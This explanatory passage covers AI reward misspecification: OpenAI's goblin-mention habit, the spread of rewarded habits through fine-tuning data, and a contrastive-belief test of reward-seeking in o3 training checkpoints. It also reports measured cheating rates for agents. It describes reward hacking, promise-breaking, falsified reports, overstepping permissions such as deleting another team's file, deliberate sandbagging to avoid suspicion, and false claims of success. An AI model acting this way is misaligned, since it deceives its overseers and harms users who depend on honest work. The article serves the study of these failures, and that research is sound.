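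With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, called Nerdy, came with instructions to be playful. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

This did not yet show that a reward was responsible, because a model instructed to be playful might mention goblins anyway. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that engineers had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score outputs containing either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

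The comparison was between answers to the same task, so the result can't be explained by some tasks producing both more goblins and higher scores. But it doesn't show that mentioning goblins itself raised the score. Playful answers may mention goblins more often, and a reward for playfulness would then score those answers higher even if the word had no effect on the score. Training could still make the model mention goblins more often, because each update makes the whole high-scoring answer more likely, including any mention of goblins.

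OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to answers without them. The team tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without those instructions, and the two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. If mentions of goblins tripled in Nerdy answers, they also roughly tripled elsewhere, from a much lower starting rate.

The habit could also spread through training data, because developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. If the reward has made mentions of goblins more common in those outputs, the next model learns the habit from them without being rewarded for it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

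### Repairing the goblin reward

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's output dropped. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered the training data. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, its output contained more mentions of goblins and gremlins than GPT-5.4's. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction discouraging these mentions and published a command for users who wanted to restore them.

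OpenAI retired the Nerdy style about four months after the first measurement. When OpenAI published its account at the end of April, GPT-5.5 still had the goblin habit, and the instruction in Codex only suppressed it. The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model on new judgments, but that would not have removed the references to goblins from the stored examples.

More serious behaviors can spread the same way. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained language models in four settings that each contained a loophole, such as a score field the model could edit. The models often learned to exploit the loophole, and fine-tuning other models on a capable model's outputs passed the exploit on to them. In some cases the usual performance measures stayed level or improved as this happened, so a developer watching only those measures would have missed the problem.

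### Giving a model opposed beliefs

An audit like this can identify the reward behind a habit, but not what the model has learned to pursue, because, as Turner argues, a rewarded system need not pursue reward. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users might have learned simply to flatter, or to work out what earns approval and provide it. Both would produce the same behavior as long as flattery earns approval.

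In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

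Prompts like that one make poor tests because a capable model may suspect it is being tested. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore trained the belief into the model. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that all described the same invented fact about what the grader rewards, and then trained the model being tested on them. None of the documents was meant to show an AI system acting on that fact, since the model could then have just copied the behavior.

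A single belief turned out not to be enough. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code and starts to use it, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. In early trials, models trained to please one authority followed the documents' preference about equally whichever authority the documents described. So the team gave each model two beliefs that conflict, and trained a second copy on the reverse:

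- Copy 1: the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in the language Python), and users prefer ordinary loops.
- Copy 2: the grader prefers loops, and users prefer list comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = share of comprehensions in copy 1 − share of comprehensions in copy 2

If copy 1 uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and copy 2 in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap is about zero if the model ignores both the grader and users, or if it uses more comprehensions merely because the documents keep mentioning them, since that affects both copies. A negative gap means the model follows users over the grader.

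For most comparisons, the team first converted each share p to log(p / (1 − p)), because a share already near 100% has little room to rise. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% are both changes of about 1.

### Checking the test on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One version learned to please the grader, another to please users, and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users.

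On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. The team points out that the original model already leaned that way and that this version had learned its role least well. The gap had still moved toward users compared with the original model. A change in the gap between versions of the same model is therefore more reliable than the sign of a small gap.

The team also ran the test on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. Averaged over the rival authorities, the grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b. It rose only from 2 to 15 points in the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had independently judged to have learned cheating less thoroughly.

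### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints had received no safety training. The experiment compared four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) on three matters of coding style. Each checkpoint yielded 36 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Each model went through 14 sets of coding tasks.

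The grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three rivals. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This suggests that later checkpoints hadn't simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened all the gaps. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and one other set but mixed on two more, and the researchers don't know why.

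Nobody is harmed by a for-loop, so the team repeated the test with honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the work without it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
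| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make an honest model dishonest. The other copy changed much more, and mostly kept its promises after learning that the grader rewards honesty. In a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in training and large late.

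Højmark and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found none that accounted for the change. They could not rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

OpenAI did not release these checkpoints, and the public version of o3 had further safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares the late checkpoint with the released model. On the report-falsifying task, the rate of bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned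 to stop writing such reasoning down. On an impossible programming task, written reasoning about graders or oversight fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

### Cheating rates in current models

Outside testers have started to publish how often released models cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was using.

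The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario.

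A low rate benefits anyone who uses the model, whatever the reason for it, but it doesn't establish what the model pursues. If an evaluator had tested the late o3 checkpoint only after it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, the evaluator would have recorded broken promises in 9% of runs and might have called the model fairly trustworthy. The same checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed the opposite. Developers who train against cheating teach a model to expect graders to punish cheating, which gives it a reason not to cheat on a cheating test. Gray Swan's figures were not designed to show what the model would do where it expects no check.

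Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in o3's training environments even as the model reasoned more and more about reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a Claude Mythos model that hid its success. The model gained access to the right answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

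A high rate also doesn't prove that a model is pursuing reward. As Turner argued, it may have learned only a trick that scores well. Distinguishing the two would require something like the opposed-belief test on the released models, and the published results for o3 are from a model that is old by the standards of late 2026.

### How often rewards go wrong in practice

The two OpenAI investigations show that a production reward can depart from its designers' intentions, get past a serious review and reach the public. They provide little evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI decided what to investigate and what to publish, and it had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The software developer Simon Willison called the company's first account of the flattery "relatively thin" but was delighted by the second (Willison, 2025). Neither account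 lists the reward signals that worked as intended or the faults that staff caught before release, so a failure rate cannot be calculated.

Both faults were also easy to notice. Users recognised the flattery within days, and anyone can count mentions of goblins. A reward that made answers slightly too confident would be harder to notice, because there would be no particular word to search for.

Counts by outsiders avoid the first of these problems, but they vary widely with the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each did 475 runs on hacking exercises and cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of them. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).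 Both sets of results come from constructed tests, so they don't show how often models cheat in everyday use.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. This is the closest thing to a rate for everyday use. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the researchers' own organisation, so they may not resemble other people's. We also can't tell from them which reward, if any, taught the agents to misreport success.

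All of these counts depend on someone recognising the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds exploits into the tasks that a program can detect with certainty. This makes the count dependable for the exploits the designers thought of. Asking models whether they cheated is not an adequate substitute. When UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit them, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.
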